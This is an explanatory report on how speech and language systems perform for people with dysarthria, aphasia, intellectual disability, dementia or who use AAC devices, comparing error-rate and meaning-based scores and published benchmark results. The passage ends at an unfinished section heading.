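# Evaluating speech and language models for people with atypical speech or cognition

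## The people, the systems and the points where an exchange can fail

Speech and language models are programs that turn what a person says or types into text, an answer or an action. They run in dictation software, smart speakers, telephone agents, chat assistants and the communication devices that some disabled people use instead of speaking. Developers train and test most of them on fluent speech and standard written text. Evaluating them for people with atypical speech or cognition means testing how well they work for users outside that range, such as a man whose speech has been slurred since a stroke or a woman who speaks clearly but loses track when a question has two parts.

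### What "atypical" covers

*Speech AI for All*, a 2026 workshop proposal on measurement by Wenzel, Pradhan and colleagues, classes fluent speech, dominant accents and dominant vernaculars as "typical". Everything else is atypical, so this group is very mixed. The differences that matter most to an evaluator are in how people's speech sounds, how they form and understand language, and how they process information.

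People with dysarthria know what they want to say, but weak or poorly coordinated muscles distort their speech. *Dysarthria in Adults*, a clinical reference page from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), traces the disorder to problems with the movements behind breathing, voice, resonance, articulation and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech). Besides blurring consonants, some speakers fade towards the end of a phrase, talk in short rushes or pause in unexpected places, which can make it hard for software to tell when they have finished. Prevalence depends on the cause. ASHA gives estimates of 44–88% of people with Parkinson's disease, 22–58% of people with an acute stroke, and 26–62% of people with neuromuscular diseases such as ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which progressively destroys the nerve cells that control muscles). These ranges are so wide that a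 single figure for the whole population would be unreliable.

Aphasia is a disorder of language itself that usually follows a stroke and can impair speaking, understanding, reading and writing. NIDCD's *Aphasia*, a fact sheet from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders, describes two well-known forms. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and drop small words, so they might say "Walk dog" when they mean a full sentence about taking the dog out. They usually know that something has gone wrong. People with Wernicke's aphasia have trouble understanding others and may speak in long, fluent sentences that carry little meaning and contain invented words, often without noticing. About 2 million people in the United States live with aphasia, according to a National Aphasia Association figure cited by NIDCD.

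Intellectual disability and dementia both change how a person processes information, but intellectual disability is lifelong, while dementia is a loss of abilities the person once had. *Defining Criteria for Intellectual Disability*, from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), requires significant limits in both reasoning and everyday skills, beginning before the age of 22. The everyday skills include language, number, time and keeping to a schedule. Down syndrome is the most common genetic cause of intellectual disability. *Significant regional inequalities in the prevalence of intellectual disability* (Nair, Chen and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 107.6 million people, or 1.39% of the world's population, had an intellectual disability in 2019, though the estimate is modelled and data are thin in many regions. Dementia is a decline in memory, thinking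 and daily functioning, most often caused by Alzheimer's disease. WHO's *Dementia* (2026) reports that 57 million people were living with it in 2021. Early signs include forgetting recent events, losing track of time and struggling to follow a conversation or find a word.

ASHA's comparison distinguishes dysarthria, marked by muscle weakness, from aphasia, marked by trouble processing language. But one stroke can cause both, and people with Broca's aphasia may also have weakness in the right arm and leg. Aphasia can occur with dementia, and in primary progressive aphasia language declines first. So an evaluator whose data has only one label per speaker, such as "stroke", often can't tell whether a bad transcript came from slurred consonants or from a word the speaker couldn't find.

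Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) is the set of methods that supplement or replace speech, from gestures and picture boards to an eye-gaze keyboard with a synthetic voice. ASHA's *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)* lists people with cerebral palsy, autism, intellectual disability and stroke among its users, along with hospital patients who can't talk because of a breathing tube. An AAC user may therefore have any of the conditions above or none of them.

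Some AAC figures count users, while others estimate how many people need AAC or may benefit from it. According to ASHA's *Back-to-School* (2026), more than 2 million people in the United States use AAC devices. ASHA's figure of 97 million worldwide, taken from a standard textbook, covers people who *may benefit*. In Britain, researchers put need at 0.5% of the population, while a survey of service providers found only about 0.0155% known to be using powered communication aids.

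### How the systems work

A voice agent, a system that holds a spoken conversation and carries out tasks, usually processes audio in a chain of steps. An endpointing step monitors the incoming sound and ends the user's turn once the person seems to have stopped speaking. Automatic speech recognition software, or a recogniser, turns the speech into text. A language model turns the text into a reply or an action, and a synthetic voice speaks the reply. *DuplexCascade* (2026), which proposes a different way to handle turns, describes most deployed systems as chains of this sort, with a separate voice activity detector dividing the speech into turns.

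The main alternative is an audio-language model, which takes sound directly as input without a separate recogniser. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Voice agents*, covers both designs and a hybrid in which one model processes incoming speech while producing its own, and another does the reasoning. Removing the recogniser does not by itself solve the endpointing problem. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) includes a turn-detection step in its general account of voice services, although some newer models handle the timing themselves without a separate detector.

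It is doubtful that a single model also escapes the recogniser's mistakes, even though it has the original audio to work from. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four audio-language models with chains built from Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, and a language model. For the three open models, the chain used the same language model that sits inside the audio version, so any difference had to come from how each system handled sound. One of the three, Ultravox, gave almost the same answers as its chain when sorting news stories by topic (agreement of 0.93 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect). When both got a story wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. They also shared mishearings. Given a question about a "mountie" on a subway, both turned the word into "Amante", lost the clue to Canada and answered New York instead of Toronto.

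Another model, Qwen2-Audio, diverged much more from its chain, so the finding varies by model. Billa also ran these comparisons on fluent synthetic voices, so they don't measure how many errors such models would make on dysarthric speech. They are still good reason to test for recognition errors, even in a system whose diagram includes no recogniser.

Text chat removes the audio. The user presses a key to finish, so the system doesn't have to guess when the turn has ended, and there is no transcript to get wrong. But the user must be able to read and write, which is also a barrier for many people with aphasia. The condition often impairs writing too, as Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication*.

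The user of a speech-generating AAC device builds a message from letters, words or picture symbols, and a synthetic voice speaks it. They select each item by touch, eye gaze, head pointing or scanning (stepping through the options until the right one comes up). Because this is slow, many devices offer word or phrase prediction. R-SPEAK, a newer prototype, records and transcribes the speech of a person with aphasia, then uses a language model to draft fuller versions, which the person can choose from or edit before the voice speaks. Such a device is itself a chain of systems, and its output may be the input to another chain.

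### One request, four users

Suppose a user wants to say "remind me to take my tablets at eight". Even from a fluent speaker, this request is ambiguous because it could mean morning or evening, once or every day. An exchange succeeds if the system saves the reminder the user wanted and the user knows what to expect. OpenAI's guide recommends a check similar to the first condition for a booking assistant, which is to listen to the spoken confirmation and then check that the system saved the correct appointment.

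A speaker with dysarthria may run out of breath between "my" and "tablets". If endpointing, which detects when a speaker has finished, closes her turn at that pause, the agent asks what she wants to take while she is still saying "tablets". *Investigating the Accessibility of Voice Assistants With Impaired Users* (Masina, Orso and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which assistants treated a long hesitation as the end of a sentence. A recogniser test on ready-cut recordings will miss this failure, because whoever cut the recordings has already decided where each turn ends. The evaluator needs to count how often the system cuts in, using live conversation or recordings streamed with their pauses intact.

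If the system captures her whole request, "remind me to take my tablets at eight", the recogniser may still output "late" for "eight" and lose the time. The word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in a correct transcript) would be only 12.5%, because one word in eight is wrong. The transcript "remind me take tablets eight" has a word error rate of 37.5%, but a language model could still set the right reminder from it.

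A speaker may also get through on the third attempt. In *Voice-Assisted Technology for People With Parkinson's Disease Experiencing Speech and Voice Difficulties*, a 2026 co-design study, people with Parkinson's disease reported speaking more slowly, loudly and clearly to smart speakers. Scoring only the final attempt credits the system with the speaker's extra work. Wenzel and colleagues suggest measuring how many times people retry before succeeding and how often they give up.

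A speaker with aphasia may pronounce every sound correctly but say only "tablets, eight". The recogniser can transcribe this perfectly, but the language model still has to work out whether it is a reminder, an order for eight tablets or a report of having taken eight. Al-Tamimi and colleagues distinguish word-finding errors based on sound from those based on meaning, and the latter are harder for an evaluator to detect. If the speaker says "nine" but means "eight", the transcript is accurate and the saved reminder matches it, but the reminder goes off an hour late.

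Only the speaker can catch that error, and the simplest way to help them do so is for the agent to read the request back. Someone with Broca's aphasia will probably catch it, but someone with Wernicke's aphasia may neither notice the slip nor follow the read-back. The safeguard could therefore work in a test with one participant and fail with another.

Scoring also depends on whether the reference transcript, the human transcript against which evaluators score the output, records every sound the person made or only the words they intended. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists, and found that the pathologists preferred transcripts of what the person produced, while people who stutter preferred transcripts of what they meant. A similar difference seems likely for aphasia,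 where a therapist needs the false starts but a reminder service does not.

A user with an intellectual disability may speak clearly but have trouble with the agent's reply. Suppose the user requests a reminder and the agent asks, "Is that a.m. or p.m., and should it repeat daily?" These are two questions, one of them an either-or, and both require an understanding of time and schedules, which AAIDD lists among the skills the disability can limit. If the user answers "yes", the agent has to guess which settings the user wants. The word error rate is zero, and the log records a completed task with a confirmation from the user. To detect the failure, an evaluator has to ask the user in plain words when the reminder will ring and compare the answer with what the system saved.

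When the user has dementia, the failure can come even later. They may forget having set the reminder and set a second one, or hear it and not remember whether they have already taken their tablets. Both cases count as successes in a test that ends with the conversation.

Some evidence suggests that cognition matters for using these systems, separately from speech. Masina and colleagues had 16 people from an Italian day centre, all with motor impairments and related language difficulties, give commands to a Google Home speaker. The best predictors of success were a general cognitive score and the ability to repeat sentences. Some attempts failed only because the person said the wake phrase and carried on without waiting for the device to respond. Sixteen people is very few for a statistical model of this kind, and the assistant was a command-driven product older than today's language-model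 agents. The researchers also demonstrated the commands beforehand and explained the word order, so the study could not show what happens when people have to find the words themselves.

The AAC user composes the request by eye gaze. After "remind me to take my tablets at", the device might offer "night" as the next word. Accepting it takes one selection, while spelling out "eight" takes several. If the user settles for "night", every later stage can work perfectly on a message that isn't quite what the user meant. A transcript score can't detect this, because the device's own text is the natural reference. The evaluator has to ask what the user meant to say or watch them compose the message.

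The exchange can also fail if the device then speaks the request aloud to a smart speaker. Wenzel and colleagues report that current systems fail to recognise the synthetic voices and atypical prosody of AAC users. A speaker that waits a few seconds after its wake phrase will also time out long before somebody has composed a sentence by eye. Storing the whole request in advance helps only with requests the user could foresee.

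### Why a good average is not enough

Published accuracy figures mostly describe typical speech, and adding a few atypical speakers to the test barely changes them. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) puts word error rates on typical speech below 5%. It also tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight speakers with dysarthria, and every service exceeded 51% on the severe group. If a test included 99 speakers with a 5% error rate and one with a 51% error rate, all saying the same number of words, the average would be about 5.5%, which would hide the fact that the service gets about half of one speaker's words wrong.

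An average for dysarthria alone has the same weakness. The leading services made errors on only 1 to 2% of words in the mild group, so a pooled figure would describe neither the mild speakers nor the severe ones. ASHA cautions that severity does not necessarily determine how disabled a person is, which also depends on what the person needs to communicate and to whom.

People whom speech recognisers fail often cannot simply use a keyboard instead. Alsayegh and Masood write that voice is the most viable, or only, means of controlling digital technology for many users with motor impairments. The conditions that weaken the muscles of speech can also weaken the hands, and *Estimation of Phoneme-Specific HMM Topologies for the Automatic Recognition of Dysarthric Speech* (2013) already cited difficulty with switches and keyboards as the case for speech control. Some people with severe motor impairments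 can use eye-trackers, head-trackers or adapted joysticks. But *Co-designing the integration of voice-based conversational AI and web augmentation* (2024) notes that voice interfaces could help most when the motor disability is severe, and that recognition gets worse as the speech impairment grows. Motor and speech impairments often occur together in cerebral palsy and ALS.

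## Word error, character error and preserved meaning

Word error rate (WER) is the standard score for a speech recogniser. Scoring software finds the fewest edits that turn the output into the reference transcript, counting substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I) words, and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Character error rate (CER) uses the same formula with characters in place of words.

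If a recogniser outputs "late" for "eight" in "remind me to take my tablets at eight", the WER is 12.5% and the CER, over 37 characters including spaces, is 13.5%. If it only drops the "s" from "tablets", WER is still 12.5% but CER falls to 2.7%, so CER better separates near misses from larger errors. But "night" for "eight" also changes only one letter and gives a CER of 2.7%, even though the user loses the time of the reminder, because neither rate weights errors by how much the word matters.

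Both rates can also exceed 100%, because inserted words add to the errors but not to N. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2025) gives the example of a speaker with dysarthria who said "open Duolingo". The recogniser output "open gulamnba", one wrong word in two, for a WER of 50%. Asked to correct the transcript, GPT-4 produced seven words of nonsense, which raised the WER to 300%.

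### The Speech Accessibility Project's scoring rules

Many recent studies of dysarthric speech use recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project (SAP). This University of Illinois programme collects speech from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke and shares it with researchers under agreement. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, set out how the project scored its first public competition:

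1. Each recording has two reference transcripts. One includes disfluencies (repetitions, fillers and false starts) and self-corrections, and the other leaves them out.
2. The scoring software computes WER against both references and keeps the lower figure.
3. If that figure is above 100%, it counts as 100%.
4. The software multiplies each utterance's rate by the number of words in the chosen reference, adds up the results and divides by the total number of words.

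Suppose a speaker says "call call my um sister" and means "call my sister", and a recogniser's score is the lower of its word error rates against the two versions. A recogniser that outputs either version scores 0%. One that outputs "call my um sister" omits one of the five words in the first version (20%) and adds one word to the three in the second (33%), so it scores 20%.

The cap is useful because recognisers sometimes get stuck and repeat themselves, and a few such outputs could dominate the average. Phukon and colleagues show a transcript full of repeated sounds that scores 255.56% even though a reader can still follow it. But the cap also hides hallucinations, meaning fluent text that corresponds to nothing the speaker said. With the cap, GPT-4's seven words for "open Duolingo" would score 100%, the same as a blank. A user who gets a blank knows to try again, but invented text might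 trigger the wrong action. In a test of ten two-word commands, nine transcribed perfectly and one with those six errors, WER is 30% without the cap and 10% with it.

A capped average also gives little information about what went wrong. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) followed the SAP conventions and found a WER of 49.5% for the model Audio Flamingo 3. Without a task instruction, the model often described the audio or commented on it instead of transcribing it, so the score did not mean that it had misrecognized half the words. A structured prompt reduced the WER to about 16%.

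Keeping the lower of two errors is fair to competitors, who may have built their systems to keep disfluencies or to remove them. But the final score doesn't show which they did, and a system that switched unpredictably between the two could still get a 0% error. For the competition's baseline, a version of Whisper, the choice of reference made no difference to the score for about 85% of outputs. Another 12% had a lower error against the version without disfluencies, and 3% against the version with them. Whisper tends to drop disfluencies, so the challenge mostly scored it on the intended words.

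### Scoring the meaning

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the weakness of WER with two systems' outputs for the question "how do you spell exercise". SemScore is the competition's measure of preserved meaning, and higher scores are better. The CER figures are calculated from the same strings, counting spaces as characters.

| Output | WER | CER | SemScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| how do you feel exercise | 20% | 12% | 41.84% |
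| how to spell exercise | 40% | 20% | 90.36% |

WER and CER both rank the first output above the second, even though the first is useless and any assistant could answer the second. The first has only one wrong word, while the second has a substitution and a deletion.

SemScore, which Phukon and colleagues developed, adds together three parts. The first is logical entailment, where a language model estimates the probability that the output and the reference each imply the other. The second is BERTScore, which turns words into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning in context (embeddings) and measures how close the two texts are. The third is phonetic similarity, which reduces words to codes for their consonant sounds and compares the codes. The formula is:

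SemScore = 0.40 × entailment + 0.28 × embedding similarity + 0.32 × phonetic similarity

The researchers fitted the weights to the average ratings of six people, who each rated the same 100 pairs of output and reference from 1 to 5 for how well the output preserved the meaning. In cross-validation, where they fitted the weights on 80% of the pairs and tested on the rest, the combined score correlated with the ratings at 0.890, higher than any of its parts alone.

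Entailment carries the most weight. The other two parts can contribute at most 60 points, so the example's score of 90.36% requires an entailment score of at least 0.76. Embedding similarity alone would be a poor guide. BERTScore gives 0.87 to "The project deadline is flexible" when the reference says that it is *not* flexible. *WER is Unaware* (2025), a study of conversations with patients, describes a recogniser that turned "not throat" into "not so", which removed a patient's denial of a symptom. Clinicians rated the error as significant, but WER was only 11.8% and BERTScore was 0.97. Alsayegh and Masood nevertheless chose BERTScore as their main measure of meaning for dysarthric speech, citing earlier evidence that it tracks human judgments of intelligibility more closely than WER does. That may well be true on average, but BERTScore can still be weak on small words that reverse the meaning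 of a sentence.

SemScore also has weaknesses. One hundred pairs is a small sample, and the recordings date from a period when SAP was recruiting only people with Parkinson's disease. The weights might differ for speakers with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The raters also had the correct text beside the output, so they were judging whether the meaning survived for someone who already knew it. A stranger reading live captions would find the meaning harder to work out. The phonetic part gives credit for sound-alikes. This makes sense for a human reader who can guess the right word, but much less for a reminder service that will store "night".

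The choice of measure mattered much less when comparing whole systems. Zheng and colleagues compared WER and SemScore for 29 of the best submissions and found a correlation of -0.9649, so systems with fewer word errors almost always preserved more meaning. The order differed mainly where systems were nearly tied. This helps justify using either measure to pick the best system, but the correlation is between averages over thousands of utterances and doesn't make WER a good guide to any single request. There were also exceptions between systems. On the final test set, two releases of Whisper had word error rates of 17.82% and 22.81% but nearly identical SemScores of 75.85% and 75.89%.

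For its second challenge, in 2026, the Speech Accessibility Project kept the cap and the two references but made CER the primary measure. It made WER secondary and dropped SemScore. According to the rules, it chose CER because CER correlates better with human judgments and is more sensitive to pronunciation variations in dysarthric speech.

The evidence for the first reason comes from typical speech. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) used 50 recordings in each of three languages from Common Voice, an open collection of volunteers' speech. Four recognisers transcribed the recordings, and 20 people per language rated the transcripts. In English, CER's ranking of the four transcripts correlated with the human ranking at 0.75, against 0.70 for WER. When the researchers first standardised the English text, as most evaluators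 do, both correlations fell but the gap widened, with CER at 0.51 and WER at 0.36. CER also matched the human rankings better in Malayalam and Arabic. It seems plausible that CER's advantage carries over to dysarthric speech, but the study didn't test this.

One reason to use character error rate (CER) is that it gives partial credit when the recogniser gets most of a distorted word right. This matters more in languages with many word endings. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) uses CER for a Czech speaker partly because one wrong suffix makes the whole word count as an error under word error rate (WER).

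The rules don't explain why SemScore was dropped. One likely attraction of CER is that it is easy to interpret. A CER of 8% means roughly eight wrong characters in every hundred, while a SemScore of 88% has no such interpretation. *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of embedding-based scores in general and proposes converting them into something like an error rate. But CER measures spelling, so it would score "how do you feel exercise" as better than "how to spell exercise". A test that reports only CER therefore needs another check on meaning, such as whether the assistant gave the right answer.

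### Averaging over words or over people

Choosing the system with the lowest average word error rate can make recognition worse for the speaker who already has the most errors. Suppose a recogniser gets 2% of words wrong for each of nine speakers and 52% wrong for a tenth, an average of 7%. A rival system that gets 1% wrong for each of the nine and 55% wrong for the tenth would average 6.4%. It would look like an improvement, although its results for the tenth speaker are slightly worse.

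That calculation weights every speaker equally, but the challenge formula weights every word equally. If the nine speakers each record 500 words and the tenth tires after 100, the error rate over all the words is 3.1%. If the tenth speaker records 1,500 words instead, the same recogniser has an error rate of 14.5%.

The same thing happens in real data, though less dramatically. Zheng and colleagues report that their baseline made errors on 17.09% of words for people with Parkinson's disease and 16.88% for people with ALS, which is nearly the same. Averaged over speakers, the rates were 18.47% for Parkinson's disease and 16.29% for ALS. The standard deviation among the speakers with Parkinson's disease was 19 points, larger than their average, so some of them must have had error rates far above it.

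The gap was larger in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026), which tested a recogniser adapted to atypical speech on SAP recordings of 124 new speakers reading or saying new sentences. Overall CER was 6.42%. When the speakers were split into four groups by how many errors Whisper made on them, CER was 1.91% in the easiest group (37 people) and 30.62% in the hardest (26 people). Weighting the four groups by the number of people in them gives about 10%, so the hardest speakers apparently supplied less text than their numbers would suggest. The overall figure is therefore misleading as a measure of how well the system works for people rather than words.

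*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) recommends averaging within each speaker before averaging across a group. It also suggests that excluding extreme speakers can make sense when a group is small, because one person's result may reflect something peculiar to that person. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing two regional accents, for example, but it is a bad way to evaluate systems for disabled people. In the example above, it would remove the one speaker at 52%, who is the main reason to run the test, and the reported average would be 2%.

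When groups are small, it is better to show how uncertain the average is. Nguyen and colleagues draw a new set of speakers at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recompute the error rate. They do this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as a range. Drawing speakers rather than recordings matters because a person's recordings resemble each other. Their panel for choosing between systems had 4,510 recordings but only 41 people. Many apparent improvements on that panel were smaller than the uncertainty, and those rarely held up on other speakers. The range should be reported in addition to results for the hardest speakers. Competitors can't calculate it on the challenge's hidden test sets because they receive only overall scores.

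### Who decides what was said

All of these scores are calculated as if the reference transcript were correct, but the person who wrote it may have made mistakes. SAP's transcribers mark a word as a guess when they aren't sure of it. Before scoring, the 2025 organisers removed the marks and kept the words. If the transcriber guessed wrong and the recogniser got the word right, it would be counted as a recognition error.

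The bigger choice is between verbatim references, which include every repetition and filler, and intended references, which include only the message. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) compared the two on the same recordings and found that they differed by 3.7% WER for TED talks and 12.1% for meetings. On the talks, Whisper's score varied between 5.7% and 7.3% depending on the reference, although it missed the same 3.8% of the intended words either way. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) made a similar comparison for dictation and found shifts of 2.2 to 4.0 points. The speakers in these studies were mostly fluent, so larger differences seem likely for people whose speech contains many repetitions.

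For stuttered speech, the choice of reference transcript can change which system ranks best. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) scored 11 recognisers on 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter, using both verbatim transcripts and transcripts of the intended words. One NVIDIA model came first against the verbatim transcripts, with a WER of 17.20%, but fifth against the intended ones, with 27.43%. Another NVIDIA model, Canary, came first on intended words with 13.85%. The paper attributes this to the models' designs. Canary predicts each piece of text partly from the text before it, which tends to smooth out repetitions, while the other model relies more directly on the sound at each moment and so tends to keep them.

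The case for intended references is that most users want their message to get through. Someone dictating an email doesn't want "th- th- the" in it, and a voice assistant needs only the command. But software that tidies up speech may sometimes change its meaning. In one clip, Canary transcribed "just kind of bur- bureaucratic stuff" as "just kind of your bureaucratic self".

Verbatim references are useful partly for clinical reasons, but they can also serve the speaker's own interests. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, interviewed a woman whose stutter an interviewer had once mistaken for incompetence. She wished an accurate record had existed so she could argue her case. Other participants saw the stutter as part of who they are and didn't want software to erase it. However, verbatim transcripts take a lot of work, and annotators often can't agree on how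 many times someone repeated a fast sound. Scoring against them also penalises a recogniser for leaving out disfluencies, which is what a person dictating wants.

Neither reference suits every purpose, so it seems best to choose the one that fits the use, state the choice, and report a score for each when both uses matter. Taking the lower error for each utterance, as the SAP rules do, works for a competition but hides information that a dictation company or a clinic would need. Researchers often don't state their choice. Toyin and colleagues reviewed papers alongside their survey of people who stutter and pathologists. They often had to infer the choice from the data, and in about 7% of the recognition papers they couldn't tell which reference the work targeted.

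Tang and colleagues also studied who should write the transcripts. They began with a widely used collection of three-second podcast clips, which people without clinical training had labelled for types of stuttering. Two researchers who stutter had relabelled 2,621 of the clips and changed more than a quarter of the labels. In most of the disagreements, the original annotators had marked a stutter where the researchers found none. For example, they marked a prolonged sound that the researchers did not hear in 288 clips, and missed a prolonged sound in only 35. Many of the supposed stutters were ordinary pauses for thought or long "um"s.

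The team then wrote new guidelines with people who stutter and with speech-language pathologists, and had four speakers check the annotations of their own recordings. The guidelines include a simple markup that lets an annotator produce both the intended and verbatim references in one careful pass. For example, an annotator writes "[pr-pr-pr-]/sprepare" when a speaker repeats the first sound of "prepare". Deleting the brackets, their contents and the code "/s" leaves the intended word, while deleting only the brackets and the code leaves the verbatim version.

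Even annotators who stutter disagreed with one another about faint pauses. One speaker explained that what sounded like repetition in her recording was how she sounds during a block, when a word won't come out. Because of cases like this, the team replaced majority voting with a chain of reviewers, each checking the last one's work, and asked community members to keep revising the annotations. The study was small and most participants had experience in advocacy, research or speech technology, so the guidelines may need changes for other speakers.

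Even the verbatim version depends on a judgment about what the speaker meant. The guidelines tell annotators to write the intended word when someone mispronounces it, so "royal plaze" becomes "royal place". But if the speaker says "royal place" and means "royal palace", the transcript keeps "place". The rule is sensible when mispronunciations are rare, but with severe dysarthria almost every word may be distorted, and the annotator then has to work out the intended word each time.

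Listeners' understanding isn't a neutral substitute either. Choi, Moya-Galé and colleagues, in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Intelligibility Assessment in Children With Dysarthria*, note that the words listeners write down depend on how familiar they are with the speaker, with dysarthria or with the test sentences. The paper also separates two goals that are easy to confuse. A recogniser for communication should output what the child meant, however hard the child is to understand, but one for measuring intelligibility should succeed and fail where human listeners do. A system that recognised the child's speech better than strangers can would therefore be excellent for communication but misleading as a measure of intelligibility.

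When a speaker with dysarthria reads a sentence aloud, the written text is usually what they meant to say, provided they read it correctly. When they answer a question freely, the speaker is the most reliable source and can often confirm what they meant by typing, pointing or choosing between versions. This works less well for people with aphasia or dementia, who may not be able to say which word they intended.

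## General-purpose speech recognition on dysarthric speech

Most people who dictate a message or talk to a smart speaker use an off-the-shelf recogniser that has not been trained on their own voice. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that, on typical speech, the best of these systems on a public leaderboard have a WER of about 4.4% overall, with about 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech.

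Two detailed studies tested off-the-shelf systems on dysarthric speech. In one, every commercial service got more than half the words wrong for speakers with severe dysarthria. In the other, the best system had an overall word error rate (WER) of 13.4%. These results are compatible because the studies tested very different mixes of speakers.

### Eight commercial services on TORGO

TORGO is a public collection of North American English speech recorded in a laboratory. It includes eight people with dysarthria, which is caused by cerebral palsy in five and ALS in three. Its severity labels are mild for two of them, moderate for two and severe for four.

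Alsayegh and Masood sent these speakers' recordings to four conventional recognisers and four audio-language models, all commercial services, on 17 and 18 September 2025. Each service ran on its default settings, with no examples of the speaker's voice and, in the main test, no written instructions. The researchers calculated WER for each recording, capped it at 100% and averaged over recordings, so a three-word sentence counted as much as a fourteen-word one.

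| Service | Type | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | recogniser | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | recogniser | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | audio-language model | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | recogniser | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | recogniser | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | audio-language model | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
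| GPT-4o Mini | audio-language model | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | audio-language model | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

For the two mild speakers, the leading services did about as well as they do on typical speech. Deepgram's medical version, tuned for clinical vocabulary, did no better overall than its standard one.

These averages combine very different outcomes. Across all the services, 9.9% of the transcripts in the severe group were perfect and 27.8% had the maximum error of 100%, meaning as many errors as words. In the mild group, 87.2% of transcripts were perfect.

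WER also varied widely among people with the same severity label. Averaged over the eight services, it was 49.3% for one man labelled severe and 77.5% for another. The mild and moderate groups have only two speakers each, so their figures may not hold for other people with those labels.

GPT-4o had the lowest error in the mild group but did worse than AssemblyAI and Whisper in the severe group, even though audio-language models can use the rest of a sentence to guess an unclear word. Its errors could also be misleadingly fluent. When a speaker read "The misguided souls have lost their way", GPT-4o returned "The soldiers have lost", which a reader would have no reason to suspect. Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors were easier to notice, and it once produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence.

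The test also left out the short phrases people use most with a voice assistant. Alsayegh and Masood kept 732 of TORGO's 3,154 recordings of these speakers, dropping those that were under three words, had no transcript or contained only instructions. They excluded short phrases because they wanted to test connected speech, and because command systems often recognise only a fixed list of phrases, which makes the task easier.

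But open-ended recognisers seem to do worse on short recordings. In *S-DiverSe*, López, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) ran Whisper large-v3 on TORGO and found a WER of 39.7% on single words and 13.0% on longer items. Their test set included speakers without dysarthria, so these figures can't be compared directly with the table above. Still, the gap suggests that a user who says only "stop" or "lights off" would get worse results than the table implies.

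### Why an instruction helped GPT-4o and not Gemini

Alsayegh and Masood then repeated the test with written instructions for the four audio-language models. The longest version described dysarthric speech, asked for a word-for-word transcript in English and told the model not to guess unclear words. Another version left out the sentence about guessing. The shortest only asked for a word-for-word English transcript.

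In the severe group, GPT-4o's word error rate (WER) fell from 60.1% with no instruction to 52.9%, 53.1% and 54.5% with the three versions of the instruction. GPT-4o Mini's fell from 66.0% to about 55% with all three. The wording made little difference, even when it described dysarthria.

The likely explanation is that the instruction kept the models in English. With no instruction, GPT-4o answered in another language on 38 of the 284 severe recordings, and GPT-4o Mini on 54. When one speaker read "Usually minus several buttons", the output looked like Welsh. With any of the instructions, the number of non-English outputs fell to eleven or fewer.

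A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each of GPT-4o's 38 foreign-language transcripts scored 100%, and would have scored about 53%, the group average, in English. Correcting all 38 would lower the average by about 6.3 points, most of the 7.2-point gain. The true contribution is probably somewhat smaller, because a few foreign-language transcripts remained and the recordings that led to foreign-language transcripts may have been harder than average.

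The Gemini models almost always transcribed in English, so they had little to gain from instructions. The longest instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's word error rate from 22.5% to 27.1% on speakers with moderate dysarthria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 68.8% to 72.9% on those with severe dysarthria. It did cut Flash's errors by about half on speakers with mild dysarthria. Instructions therefore seem worth using for models known to drift out of English, after testing on the intended users. They don't solve the problem, though, since GPT-4o with its best instruction only matched Whisper without one.

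### How often meaning survived

Alsayegh and Masood also used two automatic measures of meaning, chiefly BERTScore, which mostly gave the same information as WER. The correlation between BERTScore and WER across individual recordings was -0.95, so transcripts with more wrong words almost always scored lower on meaning.

Of 1,857 transcripts with a WER of at least 50%, only 23 (1.2%) had a BERTScore of 70 or more. This is evidence against the idea that a language model could often recover the message from a bad transcript. However, BERTScore may exaggerate how closely word errors track loss of meaning, because it also matches texts word by word and nobody has thoroughly validated it on dysarthric speech. It also doesn't measure whether a carer who knows the context would have understood.

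### Twenty-five systems on Speech Accessibility Project recordings

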